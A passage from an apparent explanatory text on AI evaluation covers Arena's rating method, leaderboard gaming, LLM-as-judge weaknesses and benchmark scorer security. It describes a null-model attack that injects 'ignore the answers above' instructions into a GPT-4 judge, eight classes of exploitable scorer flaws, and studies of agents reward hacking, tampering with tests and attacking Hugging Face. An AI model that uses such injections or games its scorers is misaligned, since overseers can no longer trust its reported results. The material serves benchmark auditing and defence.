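Software then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying the scores by about 174 puts them on the Elo scale. Arena first used Elo ratings, which depend on the order in which votes arrive. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) cites Arena's demonstration that this made the ranking noisy. Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores.

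The formula can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B does equally well against C, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time. A hundred models make 4,950 possible pairs, so not having to compare every pair greatly reduces the number of votes needed.

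Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so Arena weights the votes. If one pair meets twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much. Arena also calculates a confidence interval for each score. To find a model's rank, Chiang and colleagues count the models whose intervals lie entirely above that model's interval and add one, so several models can share a rank.

Researchers who use the votes have to decide how to count votes without a winner. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes. A ranking made this way can't show how often visitors found both answers bad.

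### What live questions add

Chiang and colleagues argued that fixed question sets rarely capture open-ended, back-and-forth use, that their items can leak into training data, and that many real requests have no single right answer to score against. Arena avoids the first and third problems, and it reduces leakage because new prompts arrive every day.

The tradeoff is that voting isn't repeatable. Nobody can rerun last spring's votes on a new model, because the visitors, their questions and the opposing chatbots have all changed.

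The questions also often repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. About a fifth of the prompts, on average, were duplicates, and 7.3 percent of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. A developer who has seen one month's prompts can therefore use them to prepare a model for the next month's.

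### Where one score per model goes wrong

Bradley–Terry assumes that a single number describes each model against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B met in 7,797 votes that didn't end in a tie. The two models' results against other models implied that the larger one should win 60.3 percent of these votes, but it won 64.7 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 105 rating points instead of 73.

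For versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the odds) were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the difference in their ratings. This is probably because similar models give answers that differ in only a few details, so the better one is easy to pick out, while a choice between two very different answers depends more on taste. Correcting for the discrepancy barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one would do better to count the direct votes between them than to subtract one rating from the other.

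The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, but Arena's change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. This would matter less if every model stayed in the comparisons, but old models are withdrawn, and their results then reflect an earlier mix of prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind and 20 percent on the second. The battles begin mostly with the first kind and shift towards the second. If D retires halfway, it misses most of the tasks it does well on, and the final ranking is different than if it had stayed. The win rates are invented, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's. The study also found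 that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

The confidence intervals depend on who votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that the public data doesn't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times. A thousand votes from one enthusiast are weaker evidence of public taste than a thousand votes from different people. Chiang and colleagues proposed detecting suspicious visitors by comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flagging a run of choices that would be very unlikely from an ordinary voter.

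### Length, formatting and tone

Arena is meant to measure how useful a model is to the people asking, but the votes record which answer they liked. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and may not check it. A long answer looks thorough, headings and bold type make it look organised, and a warm, confident tone makes it pleasant to read. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that voting favours answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrains whether they are factually correct, honest and safe.

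Readers have good reasons to prefer clear formatting. The problem, as in the 100-hour example, is that training a model to write longer and friendlier answers is probably much easier than training it to be right more often, and both raise its Arena score.

Arena's remedy is style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula. It works in four steps:

1. For each vote, software measures how the two answers differ in length and in formatting, such as the number of headings and list items.
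2. It adds these differences to the formula. The log-odds that A wins become *s*_A − *s*_B + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is one difference in style and each β is the strength of the voters' response to it.
3. It fits the scores and the β values together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.
4. It ranks the models by *s* alone, which predicts how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

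Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers are typically one unit longer and the length coefficient β is 0.3. A will win 57 percent of the votes and appear 52 points ahead. Style control attributes those 52 points to length and gives both models the same score.

AlpacaEval 2.0 makes a similar correction. It has 805 fixed instructions, and a language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. The raw win rate is the judge's average preference for the model under test. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, software fits a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the difference in length to zero and averages the formula's predictions over all the instructions. If a model's strength adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning on a typical instruction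 and its long answers add another 0.3, its raw win rate is about 60 percent and its length-controlled win rate is about 52.5 percent.

Both corrections cover only the features that somebody chose to measure, so a model can still win votes with flattery, jokes or false confidence. The corrections can also go too far. If answers that explain every step are both longer and better, the formula may attribute part of their quality to their length. No correction for style can help when voters prefer a wrong answer because they don't know it is wrong.

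### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a second-place ranking on Arena. The ranked model was a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta disclosed this in the small print of its announcement, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company experiments with many custom variants.

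Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, said it would change its policies to prevent such confusion, and promised to add the downloadable version. Its early analysis suggested that style and tone had helped the experimental version. The downloadable version joined the leaderboard a few days later, in about 32nd place according to press reports.

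The difference between second and 32nd place doesn't show how much Meta gained from tuning for voters, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a model that voters liked much less. Requiring the ranked model to be the released one would have prevented this, even without agreement on whether pleasing voters is a fair aim.

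### Private tests before release

Meta had tried many versions before the launch. Arena let developers see the scores of variants privately, release one and withdraw the rest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their makers.

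To test what a developer could gain from this, the team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Their confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way and overlap heavily. LMArena's organisers call the gap ordinary noise in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which gives the lower score as 1054. They are right, since two identical models with such intervals would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish whichever copy scored higher still benefits from the noise.

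The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. This gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

### Practising on Arena's data

Developers also learn from the conversations their models have on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.)

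To see whether the data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time but with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
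|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112 percent in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. An early abstract described this as a gain on "the arena distribution". Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, with no human votes, so the result doesn't support definite conclusions about Arena itself. The abstract of the later conference version names ArenaHard instead.

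The objection is fair, but training on Arena data would probably help with human voters too, though by less. The experiment doesn't show whether the copies merely learned Arena's patterns or became better at answering people's questions. MMLU scores can't settle this, because they don't measure how well an answer is written. Prompts from a different group of users would have made a better comparison.

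### How much of the gain from private testing is luck?

The two sides disagreed most about a simulation of private testing. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, describes the original result as a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. It objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width without using the Bradley–Terry model and mixed real differences between variants with noise.

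The revised paper estimates Bradley–Terry scores from simulated battles. In its main text and appendix, the gain is now about 50 points for 20 variants, but in a summary it is still about 100 points for 10. The 100 appears to be left over from the earlier version, since testing fewer variants can't produce a larger gain under the same assumptions. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, based on its real data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

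A short calculation explains most of the difference. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest-rated of 50 identical variants should be rated about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. A rougher formula in the paper's appendix gives 17.7 points, so the two sides roughly agree when both assume identical variants.

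The paper's 50-point gain would require the measured scores of the 20 variants to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Noise after 3,000 votes would produce a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the gain has to come from real differences between the variants.

Fresh votes can correct the inflated rating that comes from picking the best of several variants. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants with about 1,200 votes each, so that each rating has a standard error of 10 points. By the 1.54σ rule from the first section, the top variant's rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A rating based only on new votes for that variant won't have this bias, so it will be about 15 points lower on average.

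If the variants really differ in how well they please voters, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 points. The best variant will then score about 34 points above the average, and 80% of that lead (20²/22.4²) is real.

| | Lead of the best variant in the test | Lead in fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical variants | 15 points | 0 points |
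| Ten variants with real differences | 34 points | 28 points |

In the second case, fresh votes therefore remove only about a fifth of the lead, and no number of votes will remove the rest. If Arena adds the fresh votes to the old ones instead of starting again, half of the luck is still in the rating after another 1,200 votes.

Arena sees no need to remove the remaining 28 points, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the winning variant gives better answers. But if it is only more flattering, new voters will like the flattery as much as the old ones did, and the variant will keep its lead. A developer that tests ten variants will also tend to outrank an equally skilled rival that can test only one.

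On fairness, Arena replied that it lets every developer test variants as long as it has capacity, under a policy published in March 2024. It said that large companies submit more models because they build more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic laboratories in its sample, and permission to test variants doesn't help a laboratory that can't afford to build ten of them.

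Arena also disputed the paper's count of open models. The paper's figure of 8.8 percent left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which people can download but only under restrictive licences. Arena included them and counted 40.9 percent. Arena said some models appear so often because it shows the best ones more, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may well be the reason, but the practice also gives the most data to developers who are already ahead.

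### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label some scores provisional. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would stay provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

LMArena's (2025) policy, updated in September 2025, is stricter on the last point. It marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, but doesn't specify how many. It also provides for a public list of retired models and allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard.

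The paper had recommended that Arena cap the number of private variants and publish the score of every variant tested, including those that developers withdraw. The September policy does neither. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and release the one that voters like best. The preliminary label addresses the role of luck in that choice, but not any advantage the chosen variant gains from a more pleasing style.

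The policy also states that the weighting keeps Arena scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. The weighting corrects for how often two models are paired, but it can't correct for a change in the questions after one of them is retired, or for a developer's choice of which variant to release.

### Replacing the voters with a model

A new model may need weeks or months to collect enough human votes, so developers often use a language model as judge instead. ArenaHard's developers reported a 98.6 percent correlation between its results and Arena's human ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* found much weaker agreement. It compared every model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor, and repeated the test with different anchors. For a dozen anchors, the judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of between 0.43 and 0.54 with Arena's. Kendall's tau is 1 when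 two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and a tau of 0.5 means that the judge and the voters ordered three-quarters of the model pairs the same way. The two results may differ partly because they cover different models, and closely matched models are harder to order.

A judge can also be fooled in ways that no human voter would be. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives the same answer to every instruction. They first tried answers that praised themselves or asked to be picked, and the judge, a version of GPT-4, chose them less than 1 percent of the time.

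The answer that worked imitated the layout of the judge's form. It included an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. The judge processed the fake form as the real one and, because the two answers were identical, defaulted to preferring the first. Zheng and colleagues arranged the labels so that the null model would win whether its answer came first or second. This gave the null model a length-controlled win rate of 76.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

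They then added meaningless text at the beginning and improved it by trial and error, using ten instructions from another dataset. They never used the benchmark's instructions, so keeping those private would not have stopped the attack. The null model scored higher than the best verified entries on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
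| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (ArenaHard), win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the cheating look more successful. It raised the constant answer's win rate by almost 10 points because the answer was short and the formula compensates for shortness.

The attack exploited one judge and the exact wording of its forms, and it might not work on a newer judge. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the trick at once. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write answers that exploit the judge less conspicuously. When a leaderboard publishes only win rates, people have little reason to read the answers.

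## Checking the items and the scorer for shortcuts

The null model's high win rates couldn't be due to skill, so they revealed a flaw in the judge. Before releasing a benchmark, a designer can likewise test systems that couldn't succeed honestly and find out why any of them score well. The designer can check the items by hiding information a system needs to answer them, and check the scorer by trying to get a high score without doing the tasks.

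### Hiding part of each item

Researchers learned the value of hiding information through their work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large 2015 collection of such sentence pairs, researchers showed online workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.

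In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67 percent of SNLI's items, while guessing would get about a third right. The right label depends on the premise, which the classifier never saw, so it must have learned the workers' habits. The workers often made a sentence false by using a negative word such as "nobody", and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". When the researchers removed the items that the classifier got right, leading models scored much lower on the rest.

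The same check works on multiple-choice tests if the designer keeps only the answer options. People or programs often write the wrong options to fit around the right one, which can then stand out. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the researcher and blogger shash42, describes a study that trained a simple classifier to pick the right option without the question. The classifier worked from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Its accuracy gives a lower limit on how many items can be answered from the options alone.

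To check questions about pictures, the designer hides the pictures and sees whether a system can still answer. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions meant to require both text and images. According to a post by shash42, a system can answer at least half of them correctly without the images, far more than by guessing, since each question has up to ten options. Other researchers then found the same problem in other image-and-text tests. The post also lists VSI-Super, a test of spatial understanding in long videos, which a later paper showed can be solved without that ability.

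A model can score well without the picture if the options give the answer away, the wording of the question makes the picture unnecessary, or the model has memorised the item. In each case the score is poor evidence that the model can interpret pictures, but the fix differs. A designer can separate the causes by first showing the model only the options and then adding the question. If the score is at chance with the options alone and rises with the question, the designer should check the wording or look for contamination before rewriting the options.

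### What the partial score means

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with four options each, and a system that sees only the options gets 50 percent right. If it recognises the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.5

which gives *k* = 1/3. About 333 items give their answers away, and another 167 correct answers were lucky guesses. A designer who deletes all 500 correctly answered items therefore throws away 167 that may have been sound. The designer also can't use the same system to check what is left, because it will score zero on items chosen for its failures. A new classifier, trained separately, should score close to 25 percent on them if the repair worked.

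Lower scores need a significance test. Guessing on 1,000 such items gives 250 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 14. A score of 27 percent could easily be luck, but 30 percent is more than three standard deviations above chance.

Deleting items that a complete system answers correctly can make later progress look faster than it was. In an example from shash42, a designer tests a frontier model and keeps only the 30 percent of items it gets wrong, so that the model scores zero when the benchmark launches. If the model's errors were random, an equally good new model would score 70 percent. Real errors aren't fully random, since some items are harder than others, but any randomness still exaggerates the improvement. Removing items because they contain a known shortcut is safer than removing them because one model happened to solve them.

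A score at chance doesn't prove that the items are free of shortcuts. A stronger classifier might find a pattern that a simple one missed, and some patterns appear only when a system sees the whole item. For example, a system could guess that a hypothesis follows whenever the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words, and a test that hides the premise would not detect this shortcut.

A high score from a partial system, such as one that sees the answer options but not the picture, does not prove that complete systems use the same shortcut. A model that could answer from the options may still have used the picture. The designer can learn more by scoring complete systems separately on the items that the partial system got wrong. If one complete system's lead over another disappears on those items, the lead probably came from the shortcut.

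### Asking how someone would maximise the score

Hiding information works only when the designer knows what to hide. shash42 proposes a broader test, in which the designer imagines training a model on many similar items until it scores 90 percent, then asks what that model could and still couldn't do. The answer describes what the benchmark measures, which may differ from what its name suggests. The designer can then try this in practice by training a small model on similar items, or by asking a coding agent to look for ways to raise the score. shash42 recommends reading the resulting outputs, which often contain shortcuts the designer hadn't expected.

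*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because its rules look hard to get around. It is meant to measure how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics chip. The agent has to find data, write the training code and hand in an improved model. The four base models and seven target benchmarks make 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test data, change the evaluation software or submit a different model.

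shash42 asked what would raise the score most easily under these limits. Ten hours on one chip is very little for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Two of the target benchmarks also need a language model as judge, which would have to share the chip during such training. It is much easier to download worked solutions that a stronger model has written and train the small model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two highest-scoring models when the post appeared, did this in most of their runs. Much of the score therefore depended on finding the most recent strong model whose solutions were available.

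Whether distillation is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. It is a normal way to improve a small model, and an agent that does it well has a useful skill. But readers have taken PostTrainBench as a measure of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, and a developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. A designer could narrow the claim or supply a fixed dataset without other models' solutions, though a fixed dataset would give agents less freedom to find their own methods.

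Later systems support part of this analysis. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reviews several, including one that organises the search for data and another that generates new data. Others raised their scores by improving the agent's planning and workflow, so data was not the only way to improve.

A second, less obvious way to gain points is to train a model to answer in the required format. In the first published results, from March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5 percent for the untrained base models to 23.2 percent. But the base models reached 18.1 percent without training when their prompts included a few worked examples and used a simpler layout. They scored lower without these changes partly because they often failed to answer in the required format. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question,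 they averaged 8.5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5 percent, which is no better than guessing. With the paper's weights, that rise accounts for almost 4 of the 15.7 points the agent gained overall.

Learning to follow a format is part of post-training, but a much smaller achievement than learning science. Rank and colleagues report the few-shot result next to the agents' scores, so readers can see the difference. Reporting only the improvement over the base model's score would hide it.

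### When an agent can reach the scorer

An MNIST classifier can only return a digit, so it can't affect the program that compares the digit with the label. A coding agent can create files, run programs and often use the internet. If the scorer runs on the same computer, or relies on anything the agent can change, the agent may be able to raise its score without doing the task, so the benchmark also tests the scorer's security.

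SWE-bench also has this problem, besides the leaked and faulty items described earlier. The benchmark applies the agent's repair and runs the project's tests in the same container, an isolated environment for running software. It restores the official test files before running the tests, but it keeps other files the agent added, and those can change the reported test results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a short example that made almost every task appear solved.

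They also cite a model that raised its score in a simpler way. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history, which contained the official fixes. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61 percent.

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 to help designers find such problems by hand. Designers use it to check whether a task requires the target ability (task validity) and whether a passing score means that the agent did the task (outcome validity). When Zhu and colleagues inspected benchmarks, they found some that overestimated performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms, so an agent with a true score of 30 percent could score 60 percent.

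Wang and colleagues focus on the scorer and its surroundings. They studied past incidents, sorted the causes into eight classes and turned them into a list of 30 yes-or-no questions. The table pairs each class with a precaution.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect scoring | Run the scorer outside the agent's environment |
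| Answers supplied with the test | The agent can find the reference answers in its files or online | Keep answers out of the agent's reach |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as program code | Treat everything the agent submits as data |
| Instructions to the judge | A language model acting as judge follows instructions hidden in an answer | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the judge with fixed rules |
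| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts any answer that happens to contain the right words | Test it on wrong answers that it should reject |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task, or doesn't count an error as a failure | Run an agent that does nothing |
| Unverified output | The scorer relies on a report that the agent could have changed | Work out the result again from protected data |
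| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Give it only the access it needs |

Several of the classes overlap, and flaws can combine. For example, internet access may be harmless on its own, but it becomes a serious flaw if somebody has posted the answers online.

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Any task on which it scores above zero has a scoring fault. The check is quick enough to repeat after every change to the benchmark, but it can't detect flaws that an agent must act to exploit, such as a test report it could overwrite.

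A designer should also check how the benchmark counts runs that crash. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, its score is 40 percent if the software counts crashes as failures, but 50 percent if it silently leaves them out. In the second case, an agent can raise its score by crashing on tasks it can't solve.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Going through 30 questions by hand takes a long time, and a designer has to repeat the work for each new version of a benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to do it. BenchJack works in three stages:

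1. It maps the benchmark, finding the scoring code, the task files and every place where something from the agent reaches the scorer.
2. It looks for each of the eight classes of flaw and records where it finds them and how many tasks they affect.
3. It builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official software. The attack may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test.

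The last stage matters because an AI system that searches for flaws can report ones that don't exist. An attack that gets a high score without solving any tasks is much stronger evidence of a flaw than the system's report alone.

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks for agents, covering software repair, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working attack on each benchmark. On nine of them, the attack got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the tasks are so varied that one attack didn't work on every task.

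The number of flaws is a poor measure of how serious they are. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. Poor isolation or unverified output was a main cause in six of the ten benchmarks, and an attacker can exploit either one without understanding the individual tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. These were already better designed, with stronger separation between agent and scorer. Up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to under 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and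 OSWorld.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained open to attack after their round of repairs. When an agent and a scorer run in the same environment, fixing one line of code leaves the agent many other ways to interfere with the scoring. The designer has to move the scorer out of that environment, which is much easier before others start using the benchmark.

Even the zeros mean only that BenchJack found no more attacks. A different attacker, or a newer model in the same role, might still find some, as with the repairs to KataGo. Designers should also rerun known correct solutions after each repair, because a change that makes the scorer harder to fool can also make it reject correct solutions.

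### Do models use the flaws they could use?

An exploitable flaw hasn't necessarily affected any published score. BenchJack was told to find attacks, while most agents are told to do the task. An audit therefore shows that a score could be false, but finding out whether it is requires reading the run's logs.

shash42 replies that the objection is reasonable only for scores at launch. If a benchmark succeeds, developers will spend years trying to raise its scores, and both people and training methods tend to find the easiest way. That is a prediction, though a plausible one after computer chess and robot soccer. Experiments on how models behave when a shortcut is available give more direct evidence.

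*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three machine learning tasks and left agents to improve their score on a public test. The agents didn't need the shortcuts to do this. A hidden test that lacked the shortcuts showed whether an improvement was real.

In the task that produced the most reward hacking, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a person or a device. The number to predict is

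*y* = β·*x* + *b* + noise

where *x* stands for the row's 50 measurements, β for the weight of each measurement, and *b* for a fixed offset that differs from one entity to another. An agent can learn β from the training data, and this knowledge also works for new entities. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can instead look up an entity's past values and average them, which captures *b* as well. This gives an excellent public score and fails on the hidden test, where all the entities are new.

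In the second task, the training data contains planted near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random, with even odds, so no honest method can reliably score above 50 percent. Seven agents attempted these tasks in three sizes, for about 1,260 runs in total. Half of the runs included a warning against leaked data, duplicates, overlapping entities and similar shortcuts.

Two language models acted as judges, and on average they classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2 percent without the warning and 54.0 percent with it, a drop of 6.2 percentage points. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 accounted for more than half of the overall drop, going from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. The average drop for the other six agents was about 3 points, though DeepSeek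 V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

The headline rate covers more than deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation if the result did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. Looking up an entity's past values is a sensible method when a system will keep making predictions about the same people or devices, and agents without the warning could not know that the hidden test would contain new ones. The rate among warned runs, 54 percent, is better evidence that agents ignore what the user wants.

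A further judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. But an agent can recognise a shortcut without recognising that using it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of these runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2 and 34.7 percent.

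On the coin-flip task the rate was only 16.3 percent, but agents often broke their instructions by using the test labels to compare models, and the judges didn't count this unless it affected the final submission.

In a small preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues also removed four rules against specific forms of cheating from PostTrainBench's instructions. An agent then cheated in four of five runs, in one case reaching 99.4 percent on a coding test. This suggests that explicit rules help, at least against the behaviour they name. Asking the agent to log its experiments seemed to stop cheating in three other runs. The team later asked agents in BaitBench to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. The rate of reward hacking was 56.3 percent with that request and 55.6 percent without it, so the earlier improvement may have been luck.

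### What METR saw in ordinary evaluations

BaitBench measures what agents do when somebody has planted a shortcut, so its rates can't be applied to benchmarks in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' abilities, has found reward hacking in its own tests, which it designed to prevent such behavior. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

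On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have prompted it to look for a flaw and made one easier to find. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran on different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues cite METR for a rate above 30 percent of evaluation runs, but METR's figures show that rate only for RE-Bench.

These rates depend on how well the tester detects cheating. METR inspected unusually high scores and also had another model search the logs, then reviewed the suspicious runs by hand. On one set of runs from an older model, both methods found the same two cases. Inspecting high scores found one more, and the log search found two others.

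A designer can use such overlaps to estimate how many cases both methods missed. The monitoring model caught two of the three cases with high scores. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of about six, one more than the five METR knew of. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a large evaluation could use this calculation. It fails if both methods miss the same kind of cheating.

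Warnings had almost no effect on one of METR's tasks either. When told to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to reward hack in most attempts. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked whether it followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. So at least some of the behaviour doesn't come from misunderstanding the task. The 2025 chess study also found models tampering with the game, though their opponent was very hard to beat fairly.

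The scorer was also central to the most serious incident so far. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Three time horizons for one model

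When testers find cheating, how they count it can affect the score more than anything else. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks ruled out, for example to get information about hidden tests.

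| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. Discarding the runs was especially damaging because it left several of the longest and most informative tasks without data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining tasks provided almost no information about how high the horizon might be.

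METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published post, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions. Either the 11.3-hour or the 270-hour figure alone would have given readers a much more definite impression than the evidence allows.

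### How to count a run that cheated

A tester who finds cheating usually wants to know how the model would have scored without it. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and honestly solves 48 of the other 80. Without cheating, it would have scored between 48 and 68 percent, depending on how many of the 20 it could have solved honestly.

| Rule | Reported score | Error if it could have solved 4 of the 20 | Error if it could have solved 16 of the 20 |
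|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure | 48% | 4 points too low | 16 points too low |
| Discard those runs | 60% | 8 points too high | 4 points too low |
| Count cheating as success | 68% | 16 points too high | 4 points too high |

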